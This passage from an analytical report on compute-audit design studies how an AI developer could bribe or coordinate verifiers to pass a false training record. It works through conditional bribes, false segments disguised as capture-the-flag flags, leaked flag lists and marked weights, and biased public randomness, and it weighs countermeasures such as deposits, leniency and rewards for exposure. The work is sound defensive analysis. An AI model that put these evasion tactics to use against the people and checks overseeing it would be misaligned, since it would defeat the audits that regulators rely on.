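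Suppose each of the five would lose $2 million in future business if the false report stood. The developer promises each of them slightly more than $2 million if its false vote turns out to be decisive, and nothing otherwise. A verifier then loses nothing by voting falsely unless its vote is decisive, in which case the bribe covers the loss. All five therefore vote falsely, so no single vote is decisive and the developer again pays nothing. Dal Bó proves that this works for a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. It fails under unanimity because every vote is then decisive.

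He also works out what happens when the briber lacks some of its advantages. If it can pay a verifier only for their own vote, regardless of how the others vote, it must compensate a majority in full, which comes to $6 million here. If votes are secret and the briber sees only the committee's decision, it must spend slightly more than $6 million. Voters can also make binding agreements to punish anyone who votes for the briber, which can raise the price as far as their own wealth allows.

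The most important change for compute audits is a personal cost of voting falsely, which a voter bears whatever the committee decides. Dal Bó shows that a briber facing three such voters must spend at least the smaller of:

2(η + θ) and 3η

where η is the cost of casting the false vote and θ is the loss each voter suffers if the briber wins. The briber can either buy a bare majority, whose members are all decisive, or buy one extra vote so that none of them is. For a committee of five, the same reasoning gives the smaller of 3(η + θ) and 4η. A verifier's expected penalty pL belongs in η, because deposits, licences and prison sentences depend on what that verifier signed. With η at $5.8 million and θ at $2 million, the developer would have to spend about $23 million. A conditional bribe removes the cost of compensating verifiers for the committee's decision, but it can't remove the penalties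 for their own votes.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, show that bribes can be fairly cheap even when they depend only on each member's own vote. In their model, members dislike the proposal to different degrees, and they coordinate on whichever stable outcome suits them best. With three members and a maximum personal loss of 1, a briber who approaches them secretly must spend 2 to be sure of winning, because each suspects that the briber has bought only a bare majority, which would make his own vote decisive. If the briber makes the same offer publicly to all three, each expects the others to accept, and a total of about 0.89 is enough. For five members, their equation gives about 1.04 for public offers and 3 for secret ones. Moving from three verifiers to five would therefore add little to the price of a public bribe.

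### Coordination from outside the system

Zhang and colleagues show that a protocol can be safe from any participant acting alone and still fail when an outsider offers all the participants a share in a fraud. The outsider has to assure each participant that enough others will join.

A contract on a second system gives that assurance. It holds the outsider's money and a deposit from each participant who joins, and returns the deposits if too few have joined when the offer expires. In the worked example, the order to cheat would go out once three verifiers had joined, so none of them would risk casting the only false vote.

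The participants' deposits solve the other half of the commitment problem, since a verifier that joins and then votes honestly forfeits its deposit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no verifier that has joined will vote honestly if the deposit exceeds the payoff from a successful fraud plus the largest loss a participant might otherwise face. If the fraud paid each verifier $1 million and the largest loss was a $5 million fine, the deposit would have to exceed $6 million. Once everyone has joined, a verifier that defects on its own earns less, so the conspiracy is as stable as honest reporting was before.

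The proof requires a second system that bribes cannot corrupt and that has accurate information about how participants behaved. It also assumes that a successful fraud pays more than honesty, so the theorem does not apply if each verifier's share of the proceeds is smaller than its expected penalty pL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that secure systems need either some participants who stay honest at a loss or the threat of prosecution.

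### What Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues implemented three bribery contracts for Ethereum, a large blockchain. Its participants, called validators, each deposit 32 ETH, its currency, and vote on which transactions to record. The researchers released the software and measured its running costs. Setting up a contract cost $5 to $8 at July 2025 prices, and offering or collecting a bribe cost at most about $2. They did not attack the live network, so the bribe sizes come from their models.

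One contract buys votes to replace a block of transactions that validators have just approved. In every case where the attack would succeed, the bribes total less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334. A validator doesn't forfeit its deposit for this kind of vote, so the bribe only has to exceed the small reward it gives up. The deposits behind Ethereum therefore don't deter this attack, even though they were worth about $115 billion, which many people take as the cost of attacking the network. A verifier's $58 million deposit would likewise not deter a bribed verdict if the rules punished a forged signature but not a wrong verdict.

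Another contract pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the votes. Raising the largest holder's share from 23.9% to 33%, which could threaten the network's ability to keep running, would require paying about 318,000 validators 9.23 ETH each to leave. The total would be roughly 2.9 million ETH, or $13 billion at the September 2025 price. By this estimate, the briber would lose money unless it also gained more than 250,000 ETH a year from outside the system.

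The remaining contract sells influence over Ethereum's public random numbers, which matters for any audit that chooses its sample using public randomness. Ethereum combines contributions from 32 validators in turn to produce each number. A validator cannot choose its contribution, but it can withhold it. A party that controls the last k turns can compute the 2ᵏ possible results and pick one. The contract lets others bid for the result they want, and pays the seller once the public record shows which contributions the seller withheld.

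In the worked case, a developer that bought influence over the last five turns could choose among 32 samples, which would raise its chance of escaping detection from 0.6% to about 18%. Small frauds benefit much more. If only 50 of the 1,000 segments are false, choosing among four samples raises the chance from about 60% to 97%. The same market could influence the selection of verifiers. If 20 of a pool of 100 are corrupt, the chance that they take a majority of five seats rises from about 5% to 20% when the developer can choose among four draws, and to 83% with 32 draws. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues recommend a source of randomness that no contributor can bias.

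### Evidence of use

People have tried such bribes on a small scale. Kleros, a blockchain-based court in which paid jurors vote on disputes, ran a pilot called Doges on Trial, where jurors ruled on submitted images. According to Kleros' *Cryptoeconomic Deep Dive Doges on Trial*, some participants put text in their images promising jurors a share of the payout. These offers won few votes, perhaps because jurors had to trust the briber to pay. Attackers also launched several P + epsilon attacks on the pilot, using smart contracts to guarantee payment.

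As of 2023, Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered the kind of attack they describe. They suggest this is because such attacks are hard to publicise and coordinate, participants don't want to destroy the value of their own holdings, and some participants are honest. Buterin finds the same weakness in Bitcoin and also suspects that altruism helps explain why it has survived.

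The closest precedent for a committee of five is a jury. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa avoided conviction in 1962. According to a former associate's testimony, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered them little and made little effort to hide it. One juror was content with a promise of support for a promotion. Hoffa kept making offers even after a juror reported him, and he later went to prison for jury tampering. A contributor to the forum discussion says that both sides in the *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* takeover battle made shareholders offers that worked like P + epsilon bribes.

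### From many voters to a few verifiers

The very low bribes in this literature depend partly on there being many voters. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that bribing a majority can cost less than earlier estimates when each participant is small, because each participant's choice barely affects the outcome and others bear most of the damage. In a committee of five, each verifier is far more likely to decide the outcome and may have a business to lose. The $334 attack is therefore a poor guide to the cost of buying a false verdict on a frontier training run.

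A small committee is also easier to police. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, bribery costs less when the offers are public, but a developer can hardly make a public offer to five named verifiers without the regulator hearing of it. A contract on an open blockchain would leave a permanent record of the offer, although Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect that cryptographic methods could hide who took part.

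But having few verifiers also helps the developer, because it knows whom to approach and can show each verifier privately that the others have received the same offer. It can also do without a contract if it expects to meet the same verifiers at the next audit, since either side can then punish a broken promise by refusing to deal again. It could pay with a consulting job two years later, which would be much harder to trace to the vote than money in escrow.

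## Planted checks and compared answers

If verifiers have stopped replaying segments, a developer doesn't need to bribe them. The main remedy is to hide something in the training record that only a verifier who replays segments will find. This can get verifiers to do the replays, but the most developed version also gives a dishonest developer somewhere to hide false segments.

### Why honest checking is unstable

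The verifier's dilemma is that when deterrence works, verifiers have nothing to find, so they stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) trace the term to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues and cite studies of Ethereum in which verifiers often stood to gain by skipping checks.

Zhao and colleagues prove by contradiction that no payment rule can make everyone honest when verifiers report only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a rule did, and consider one verifier in the worked case while the developer and the other four verifiers behave honestly. Because the developer's report is true, replaying it will always lead to "pass". The verifier can therefore send "pass" without replaying anything, receive the same payment and save $432,000. It prefers to skip the work, which contradicts the assumption that the rule made everyone honest.

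This rules out only outcomes in which everyone is certain to be honest. Outcomes with some cheating can be stable. *It Takes Two* gives the example of opML, a scheme for checking AI computations on a blockchain, where developers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check. Even with a $1 million bonus for catching a cheat, verifiers keep checking only if about 4% of reports are false. That rate might be acceptable in a market for cheap computation, but it is much harder to accept in compute audits, where the rules may be meant to prevent even a single hidden run.

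Verifiers may also do only part of the work. Zhao and colleagues consider a case where each verifier is supposed to check 50 of 1,000 segments and dishonest developers falsify a tenth of the 1,000. They calculate that a verifier gains by stopping after 20 to 30 replays, even if many reports are false, because that many replays are very likely to find the fraud.

The impossibility proof assumes that reports contain only "pass" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checks cost something. It does not apply to a scheme that changes any of these assumptions.

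### Errors planted on purpose

Truebit, a protocol designed by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner for outsourcing heavy computations from a blockchain, changes the second condition. It introduces deliberate errors, known as forced errors, and rewards verifiers for finding them. Verifiers then have something to look for even if nobody is cheating. (Truebit also needs a procedure for settling disputes about who is right.)

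The reward for finding a planted error has to cover the cost of the checks that find nothing as well. If one audit in 20 contained a planted error and a full check cost $432,000, the reward would have to exceed $8.64 million.

Planting errors is harder in training reports. Zhao and colleagues considered mixing whole false reports in with the real ones, but found problems. If nearly every segment of a planted report is false, one replay exposes it and the verifier has no reason to do the other nine replays. If only a few are false, someone must carry out most of a training run to make the decoy. A developer can't simply insert a false segment into a genuine run either, because each segment starts where the last one ended and the error could spoil the finished model.

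### Capture the flag

In the "capture-the-flag" protocol, the developer plants harmless differences by training some segments in an alternative but equally valid way. Verifiers earn money by identifying those segments.

The alternative is to fix the order of the training data. Training normally shuffles the data at random, so two honest runs of the same segment can end in slightly different states. An earlier proof-of-learning scheme allowed for these differences, and attackers exploited the allowance. Zhao and colleagues instead use a designated seed, a number that determines the shuffle, so a replay with the same seed should reach the same end state. Because different machines may still round numbers differently, Zhao and colleagues suggest high precision and a very small tolerance.

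The protocol works as follows:

1. Each segment has an ordinary seed and two flag seeds, one for each type of flag. The developer secretly picks which segments to flag, always fewer than half, and trains those with a flag seed. This costs no more than ordinary training.
2. The developer publishes hashes of its saved states and a hash of its flag list, so it can't change either one later.
3. Five verifiers each contribute a random number, and the combined result determines which segments they all replay. The developer then hands over the states before and after each of those segments.
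4. A verifier first replays a segment with the ordinary seed. If the result doesn't match, it picks one of the flag seeds and replays the segment again. If that fails too, it reports the other type of flag without a third replay.
5. Each verifier publishes a hash of its answers. Once all the hashes are in, the verifiers reveal their answers and the developer reveals its flag list. No verifier can wait to copy another's published answers.
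6. Three matching answers settle a segment. The developer passes only if these agree with its flag list on every segment checked. If no three answers match, the developer fails, and so do all the verifiers on that segment.

A verifier that agrees with the majority receives a reward R₁ for a flag and nothing for an ordinary segment. It loses 2R₁ if it disagrees with the majority or if there is none. Zhao and colleagues require:

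R₁ > r(2/η + 1)

where r is the cost of replaying a segment and η is the share of segments with flags. At $43,200 per replay and a flag rate of 40%, R₁ must be at least about $259,000.

At that reward, an honest verifier makes an average profit of $43,200 per segment, after paying for a second replay whenever it meets a flag. (The paper's formula charges for only half of the second replay, so it slightly overstates the profit.) A lazy verifier that reports every segment as ordinary loses about $207,000 per segment. The second type of flag stops verifiers from skipping the second replay. If there were only one type, a verifier could infer a flag as soon as the ordinary seed failed. A verifier that guesses between the two types at that point loses $130,000 on average, while one that pays for another replay earns $216,000.

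Ten segments would contain four flags on average, so the agency would pay each verifier about $1.04 million. Paying five verifiers would cost $5.2 million, or 12% of the $43.2 million value of the declared run's chip time. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, verifiers would then profit from honest checking but not from laziness as long as fewer than about one report in 15 is false, even if two of the five collude.

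### What the experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues tried the scheme on MNIST and CIFAR, two standard collections of small images. Each run had five verifiers and 1,000 segments, a fifth of them flagged. When each verifier checked 50 segments of an honest run, its work took 6.1% as long as the training. Each verifier also had to receive saved states amounting to 14% of the data generated during training for MNIST and 18% for CIFAR.

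Five of the tested attacks, including submitting a stolen model and inventing all the saved states, falsified every segment and so never succeeded. Developers that falsified only some segments sometimes passed. But when verifiers checked ten or more segments, these developers lost money unless they trained at least 90% of the run honestly. That calculation includes the developer's pay for training and its savings from cheating, but not what it might gain from a hidden run.

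The experiments were tiny compared with the worked case. An honest run took about 46 minutes on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and the larger model took up 163 megabytes, so the results don't show whether replays would match closely enough across thousands of chips. All the attacks came from the developer's side, so the experiments didn't test bribery.

### False segments disguised as flags

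Suppose the developer lists segment 417, which it invented, as a type 1 flag. An honest verifier fails to reproduce it with the ordinary seed, tries one of the flag seeds, fails again, and reports the type it didn't try. Each verifier is equally likely to report type 1 or type 2, so a majority of five honest verifiers will support the developer's claim half the time.

Each verifier the developer buys reduces the number of lucky guesses it needs from the others. If it buys one, at least two of the other four must report type 1, and the chance that fewer than two do is 5/16. If it buys two, at least one of the other three must report type 1, and the chance that none does is 1/8. If it buys three, it doesn't need any lucky guesses from the other two.

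If 40% of segments carry flags, the developer in the worked case can list all 400 invented segments as flags and the 600 genuine ones as ordinary. Let κ be the chance of catching a false segment that the committee replays. The report then passes ten replays with probability (1 − 0.4κ)¹⁰.

| Verifiers bought | Chance of catching a false segment when replayed | Chance that the report passes ten replays | Replays needed to cut that chance to 1% |
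|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 11% | 21 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 26% | 35 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 60% | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

If the verifiers did the work and reported only "match" or "mismatch", this report would pass just 0.6% of the time, even with two of them bought. The flags get verifiers to do the work, but they also make fraud easier to hide and the first two votes worth buying. If the hidden run is worth $17.3 million, the better odds of passing make the first vote worth about $2.7 million, the second $5.8 million and the third $6.9 million.

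At a lower flag rate of 20%, the developer can disguise only half of its false segments, and its chance of passing falls to about 3% with no bribed verifiers and 8% with two. The average payment to verifiers hardly changes, because the reward for each flag rises as flags become rarer. However, honest checking stops paying once about one in 30 reports is false, rather than one in 15.

A more serious problem is that, under the scheme's rules, a verifier loses nothing by selling its vote on segment 417. Honest verifiers are guessing between two flag types there. If only one verifier has been bought, its vote for type 1 has the same 11/16 chance of joining the majority as an honest guess, so both votes earn the same on average. Zhao and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their payment table.

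The bribed verifier also has an excuse if someone later proves that segment 417 is false. It can claim that it tried type 2, failed, and reported type 1 by elimination, as the protocol instructs. Without an independent record of its replays, the probability of exposure in the bribe-price formula is then close to zero.

With a third replay, three honest verifiers that tried every seed would all report the segment as invalid and outvote two bought ones, which would bring the chance of passing back down to 0.6%. For an honest report, each verifier would spend $86,400 on about two extra replays. But the verifier's dilemma returns, because a verifier finds something in the third replay only if the developer is cheating.

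In *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025), by contrast, if one verifier's answer differs from the flag list, other verifiers in its group replay the segment with the seed the developer claims to have used. If the replay fails, the developer is at fault; otherwise, the dissenting verifier is. A false segment therefore escapes the second check only if every honest verifier happens to guess the type the developer listed.

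If all five verifiers replay the same ten segments and the second check is honest, the false report in the worked case would pass about 0.7% of the time with no verifiers bribed, 1.3% with two and 3% with three. The assumption that the second check is honest is weak because the verifiers who carry it out belong to the same group. A bribed majority could confirm the false segment and have the honest dissenter punished.

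Cao and colleagues also have the trainer upload its saved states to shared storage. They object that Zhao and colleagues' scheme sends the states straight to the verifiers, so anyone checking later has to trust the verifiers' verdict. Shared storage would make it easier to expose a bribed verifier, but a frontier developer is unlikely to put its model's weights where outsiders can read them.

### Paying for answers that agree

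Capture-the-flag scores verifiers partly by comparing their answers, because nobody in the system is trusted to know the correct ones. Economists call the general approach peer prediction. It sets payments so that people do best by reporting what they saw, even though the payer can't check their reports.

An example in *It Takes Two* shows why this can work. Half of the segments carry flags, split evenly between two types, and each verifier replays a random half of the segments. If a verifier finds a type 1 flag in a segment, there is a 1/2 chance that any other verifier found it too. If it hasn't replayed the segment, it can estimate only a 1/8 chance that another verifier found a type 1 flag there. Suppose that reporting type 1 earns $3 if another verifier agrees and loses $1 otherwise. A verifier that found the flag earns $1 on average, before the cost of the replay, while one that guesses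 loses 50 cents on average.

The paper asks a payment rule to meet three conditions, each of which assumes that the other verifiers are honest:

- A verifier that checks and reports truthfully at least covers its costs.
- A verifier that checks and then reports something else makes no profit.
- A verifier that reports without checking makes no profit.

The stronger version adds a safety margin, δ. Honest verifiers must gain at least δ on average, and those using any other strategy must lose at least δ. The paper proves that suitable payments exist for two verifiers under fairly mild conditions. For a larger committee, the method scores each verifier against every other member and averages the results.

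The margin protects honest verifiers from dishonest colleagues. If N is the largest possible reward or penalty, each dishonest member of a committee of n can change an honest member's average score by at most 2N/(n − 1). Honesty therefore remains the best strategy as long as the number of dishonest members is no more than:

δ(n − 1)/2N

With five verifiers, the limit is 2δ/N. An honest verifier's profit can't exceed the largest reward, so δ is always smaller than N and the limit is below two, which means the guarantee covers at most one dishonest verifier out of the five.

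The formula favours wide margins and small penalties, although large deposits are a standard defence against bribery. If a verifier lost a $58 million deposit whenever its answer differed from its colleagues', three bribed verifiers could ruin an honest one. A penalty that large makes sense only when something other than the colleagues' votes determines who pays it.

Small penalties also make bribes affordable, because the paper's conditions don't account for outside payments. Scores stay between −N and N, so a bribe of slightly more than 2N always covers the loss from a false answer. In capture-the-flag, the most a verifier can lose by changing one answer is 3R₁, or about $778,000. That is far below the $5.8 million expected loss from a 10% chance of losing a $58 million deposit.

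The guarantee is also limited to colluders who share their earnings but not their findings. If they share findings too, one can do the replays while the others copy its answers. *It Takes Two* also shows that under any pairwise scoring rule that rewards agreement, colluders who saw different things gain by reporting the same thing. It describes the effect of copying as fairly benign, since at least one member has done the work. That is reasonable if laziness is the only concern, but copying would help a developer who can pay bribes. If three verifiers rely on one member's replays, the developer can get three votes by bribing that member.

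### Without an honest majority

*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) examines what can still be recovered when most participants are dishonest. Asking several machines for the same result is a common way to correct errors, but it normally requires an honest majority. Without one, an attacker who wants to disrupt the process can cause the person collecting the answers to reject them all.

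They point out that machines in decentralised systems usually earn money only for answers that the collector accepts, so an attacker that wants to be paid has a reason not to wreck the whole process. Under this assumption, they report a non-zero probability of recovering the correct data even when most machines are dishonest. Adding more dishonest machines doesn't change the equilibrium, which would be useful against a single owner who registers several verifiers.

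This helps less against a developer that pays bribes. A non-zero probability may still be small, and three bribed verifiers can lie and still be accepted, because their false verdict wins the vote. The approach may work better for reported numbers such as utilisation, where a small error does little harm, than for a vote on whether a segment matches.

### A verifier that does the work and lies

A planted check shows whether a verifier did the work, but it tests honesty only if the verifier can't tell the planted item from a real fraud. A verifier can tell flags from fraud, because a genuine flag, unlike an invented segment, can be reproduced with one of its designated seeds. A bribed verifier could therefore do every replay, report every genuine flag correctly, lie only about segment 417, and still have a perfect record on planted checks.

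The developer wrote the flag list, so it can also give the list away. Zhao and colleagues don't analyse this, but their payment rules make it very attractive. Three verifiers who have the list can copy it without replaying anything. They form the majority and, in a ten-segment sample with four listed flags, collect about $1.04 million each. The two honest verifiers lose an average of $1.12 million each, including the cost of their replays, because their guesses on the false segments often disagree with the majority. The agency would then be paying much of the bribe. Sealing the votes doesn't help, because the three agreed on their answers beforehand.

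Someone other than the developer could plant the checks. A third party that placed the flags would have to tell the developer where they are, because whoever trains a flagged segment has to know which seed to use. But an agency could take the ten sampled segments, add an eleventh whose end state it has altered, and give all eleven to the verifiers without labels. The agency would have to compare the published hashes itself, since a verifier that could see them would spot the altered state immediately.

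This would work with plain "pass" or "fail" answers, because even an honest developer's audit would contain a mismatch. The number of altered segments would have to vary between audits, or verifiers would learn to stop after finding the last one.

Suppose the sample contains four false segments and one that the agency altered. A bribed verifier finds five mismatches and has to report only the agency's. If it can't tell which one that is, it will guess wrong four times out of five. Raising the probability of exposure from 0.1 to 0.8 in this way would cut L, the loss per verifier needed to protect the committee, from about $58 million to $7.2 million.

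But the verifier may not have to guess. It could send the developer a hash of each end state, only a few dozen characters long, and the developer could look for the hashes in its own records. The one missing from those records must be the agency's. To prevent this, verifiers would have to work without outside contact until they had voted, perhaps on an isolated cluster like the one Shavit proposes. The agency would also have to keep its own staff from selling the answers.

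Even isolation might not be enough, because the developer makes up the false end states and can mark them in advance, for example by giving a few of the model's weights an agreed pattern of digits. A bribed verifier that knows the pattern can recognise the developer's false segments without sending a message. The verifier would still have to replay the unmarked segments to find the one the agency altered, so the planted check would make it do most of the replaying before it lied.

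## Deposits, fines and rewards for exposing a bribe

A bribed verifier can replay every segment, lie about one and still pass a planted check. To prevent this, an agency has to make lying less profitable. It can require a deposit that the verifier forfeits for lying, or reward whoever exposes the bribe. Dong and colleagues use three smart contracts to do both, in a setting where a client pays two cloud providers to run the same task and compares their answers.

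### The Prisoner's contract

Under the Prisoner's contract, each provider puts down a deposit, d, before it starts. If the answers match, the client pays each provider a fee, w, and returns the deposits. If they differ, a trusted third party recomputes the task for a fee, ch, and any provider that gave a wrong answer loses its deposit. A provider that gave the right answer gets its fee, its deposit and whatever remains of the other provider's deposit after the third party's fee.

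If the task costs c to compute, an honest provider with a cheating partner earns:

z = w − c + d − ch

Suppose c is $10, w is $12, ch is $30 and d is $45, which makes z $17. The providers can agree on a false answer in advance, and inventing one costs nothing. Each then faces these profits:

| Own answer | Partner answers honestly | Partner sends the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $2 | $17 |
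| Agreed false answer | −$45 | $12 |

An honest answer pays more in both columns. Both providers would be better off colluding, at $12 each instead of $2, but each knows that the other could earn $17 by betraying it. Betrayal has to pay more than collusion (z > w), which requires:

d > c + ch

The threshold here is $40. With a deposit of $38, betrayal would pay only $10, and two providers that each expected the other to cheat would both cheat.

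### The Colluder's contract

The providers can get around this with a contract of their own. The one that proposes the plot, called the ringleader, pays in a bribe, b, and a deposit, t. The follower also pays in a deposit of t. If both send the agreed false answer, they get their deposits back and the follower receives the bribe. If only one sends it, that provider receives all the money in the contract.

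The ringleader saves the cost of the computation but pays the bribe, so it gains only if b < c. With a bribe of $5 and deposits of $58, the two contracts together produce these profits:

| Ringleader's answer | Follower's answer | Ringleader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | $7 | $17 |
| False | Honest | $13 | −$41 |
| Honest | False | −$46 | $18 |
| Honest | Honest | $2 | $2 |

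The follower does best to send the false answer whatever the ringleader does. The ringleader can work this out, so it compares $7 with −$46 and sends the false answer too. Dong and colleagues set the size of the deposit at:

t > z + d − b

In the example, t must exceed $57 to cover the case where the ringleader sends an answer that is neither the correct one nor the agreed one. The follower could then earn $17 by answering honestly, so it must earn more than that by keeping to the plan.

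If the providers already expect each other to keep to the plan, t can be far smaller, and any value above $5 makes betrayal unprofitable for both.

### The Traitor's contract

The client could offer a bigger reward for honest answers, but the providers could respond with a bigger deposit, and so on without end. The Traitor's contract avoids this by letting a provider report the plot while appearing to go along with it. It works as follows:

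1. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract, then tells the client before signing it itself.
2. The client puts w + 2d − ch, or $72, into the Traitor's contract. The follower puts in $30, enough to pay for a recomputation.
3. The follower joins the plot and sends the agreed false answer under the Prisoner's contract. It also computes the correct answer and submits it under the Traitor's contract.
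4. The client calls in the third party, which finds that both providers sent false answers. Both lose their $45 deposits.
5. The follower gets its $30 back and receives the $72. Because it sent the agreed answer, the Colluder's contract also returns its deposit and pays it the bribe.

A follower that exposes the plot ends up with $22 after paying $10 for the computation, compared with $17 for staying silent and $2 for refusing to collude. The ringleader loses its $45 deposit and the $5 bribe, when it would have earned $2 by being honest, so it never proposes the plot. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty by both providers is the only sequential equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each party's choice is its best at every stage, given what it knows.

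The scheme is also cheap for the client, which collects $90 in forfeited deposits and pays out $102. A correct answer therefore costs it $12, half of what it would have paid two honest providers. In 2017, running each contract on Ethereum cost less than $1.

A provider that reports collusion when both answers are correct loses its $30, for a net loss of $28. The scheme excuses only the first provider to report, because excusing both colluders would leave nobody to punish.

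Dong and colleagues argue that the colluders would gain nothing from a further contract, because once the third party steps in, each provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But a ringleader could add a clause that takes the follower's deposit and bribe if the client calls in the third party after the answers match. The ringleader could tell that someone had reported, because only then does the client call in the third party after matching answers, and the dispute is recorded on the blockchain. Reporting would then cost the follower $41. The client could respond by ordering some recomputations at random, so that a dispute would no longer prove that someone had reported.

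### An honest referee and repeatable work

The contracts depend on a third party that can recompute the task and won't take a bribe. Anyone who bribed the third party would decide the verdict, and honest verifiers could lose their deposits. In the example above, an honest provider overruled by a corrupt third party would lose its $45 deposit and the $10 it spent on the computation.

The task also has to give the same result each time, but repeated training runs match only to within rounding differences. Dong and colleagues treat accidental errors and fraud alike, because a client can seldom get the evidence to tell them apart. If an honest compute verifier had a 0.5% chance per audit of losing a $58 million deposit through a technical fault, it would lose an average of $290,000 per audit. Its profit in the worked case is only $43,200 per audit, so it would have to charge much more or refuse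 the work.

An agency could confiscate small deposits for mismatches and large ones only for proven bribery. But a replay alone can't prove bribery, so the agency would need other evidence.

### When a false report is worth more than the deposit

Dong and colleagues also assume that no money comes from outside. Suppose an outsider promises each provider an extra payment, B, if the client accepts the false answer. Staying silent would earn each provider $12 + B, while betraying the other would still earn $17. Any B above $5 would therefore keep both silent. To restore honesty, the deposit has to satisfy:

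d > B + c + ch

Their suggestion of a larger deposit fails if a verifier cannot raise the required amount, B. If a hidden run were worth $1 billion, the developer could offer three verifiers $333 million each. With a 10% chance of exposure, each verifier would have to deposit $3.3 billion to satisfy the bribe-price inequality.

Even the $58 million deposit in the worked case would be expensive. If capital costs 8% a year, each verifier would pay $4.6 million a year to maintain it, almost ten times its fee for the audit. The whole committee would pay $23 million a year, more than the $17.3 million of chip time the developer is trying to hide. Only large firms could take part, which would leave the agency with fewer verifiers to choose from.

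Using one deposit for several audits would spread the cost, but a verifier can lose it only once. If it covered ten audits at once, a verifier that sold all ten verdicts would risk only $5.8 million on each. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that providers with many clients would need large cash reserves, and mention pooling or insurance as possible remedies. But insurance could weaken the deterrent, because a verifier whose insurer pays the penalty has less reason to refuse a bribe.

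Fines have a similar limit. In Polinsky and Shavell's model (2001, *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*), no fine can exceed the wealth of the person who pays it, and the best fines for bribery are the largest possible within that cap. In practice, courts and employers may refuse to impose such large fines. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that fairness and constitutional limits require governments to make the punishment fit the crime, even though ruinous penalties are optimal in some economic models.

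A reward for reporting a bribe can be much smaller than a deposit. In the worked case, the developer can offer each of three verifiers up to $5.8 million. A deposit must be ten times that, because a verifier that takes the bribe has only a 10% chance of losing it. A verifier that reports the bribe is certain to collect the reward if a recheck confirms the fraud, so a reward of slightly more than $5.8 million is enough. The developer would then have to pay all three verifiers more than the reward, because a single report would defeat the plan.

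The reward for reporting a bribe could come from the developer's deposit. A large developer can put up much more than an auditing firm. A bribed committee can't protect that deposit if the agency rechecks the evidence whenever someone reports a bribe. However, if three verifiers secretly have the same owner, none of them will report the others, and only the risk of losing their own deposits will deter them from misreporting.

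### Wages and bounties for enforcers

Economists have studied the same problem among police officers and inspectors. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) describes a scheme in which the government pays enforcers enough over two periods to make honesty worthwhile, given the size of the bribe and the chance of being caught. The government can recover the cost of the high wages by charging enforcers an entrance fee for the job.

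A compute agency could do the same by selling a verifier a five-year licence for $58 million and returning the money through higher fees. This works much like a deposit, except that the verifier has less left to lose after each payment. The verifier would be cheap to bribe by its last audit, unless the agency held back most of the money until the licence expired.

As an alternative, Becker and Stigler propose making enforcers partners in victims' claims for compensation, so that enforcers profit from exposing an offence. They also advocate privatising law enforcement. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to their article, argues that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than they believed.

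Polinsky and Shavell show how bribery weakens a fine. In their example, the fine for an offence is $10,000, but an offender who is caught can pay the officer $7,000 instead. Officers can also extort $7,000 from innocent people by threatening to frame them. Because innocent people may also have to pay, people have less to lose by committing the offence. With an 11% chance of detection, honest enforcement deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence, and corruption lowers that threshold to $539.

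A reward can stop the bribery. Let f be what the offender loses if the enforcer reports it, q the chance that a bribe comes to light, and F₁ and F₂ the fines on the offender and the enforcer if it does. In the model, a reward r stops bribery if:

r ≥ f − q(F₁ + F₂)

The developer in the worked case could bribe the inspector who counts its chips to leave out 4,000 of them. Suppose the developer would lose $17.3 million if the count were honest or if the bribe were discovered, and discovery would cost the inspector $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the reward for exposing the bribe has to be about $15.5 million.

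An inspector who can earn that much might invent chips that don't exist. If u is the chance that the agency exposes a false accusation and K is the fine for making one, a reward doesn't encourage false accusations as long as:

r ≤ uK/(1 − u)

If K is also $1 million, the agency must be able to expose false accusations at least 94% of the time. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a government generally has to choose between a reward low enough to prevent framing and one high enough to prevent bribery, because exposing false accusations costs money. Compute audits may be an exception, because a recount can settle how many chips a building contains, and replaying one disputed segment costs about $43,200, far less than a reward of $15.5 million. The model, like the Prisoner's contract, assumes that whoever investigates bribery is honest.

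Punishing extortion directly could make matters worse. An innocent developer may be better off paying an inspector who demands money than facing a false accusation. Polinsky and Shavell find that penalties for extortion either fail to stop it, which raises the cost to innocent people, or lead enforcers to frame people instead. They accept that this conclusion might change under other assumptions. It seems better to make false accusations unprofitable, so that the threat of one isn't credible.

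Higher penalties for verifiers can also backfire. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and find that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution. One possible reason is that the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a motive to look for violations. If the penalty makes taking a bribe too risky and nothing else rewards him for looking, he may stop. Mookherjee and Png still consider bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and recommend eliminating it. A large deposit for verifiers therefore needs to come with a reward for finding false segments, or verifiers may stop replaying segments.

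Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, expected both a higher chance of detection and a higher wage to deter corruption more than the underlying crime, because penalties and wages affect the monitor directly but the person being monitored only indirectly. They designed an experiment to test this. Unlike most earlier experiments, it didn't fix the size of the bribe in advance.

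### Leniency for the first to confess

An agency could promise immunity to the first person who confesses to a bribe. This makes silence riskier, because someone else may confess. Suppose each of three bribed verifiers has a 10% chance of exposure by ordinary means and thinks each of the other two has a 10% chance of confessing. The total chance of exposure is then about 27% (1 − 0.9³), and the loss needed to deter each verifier falls from $58 million to about $21 million.

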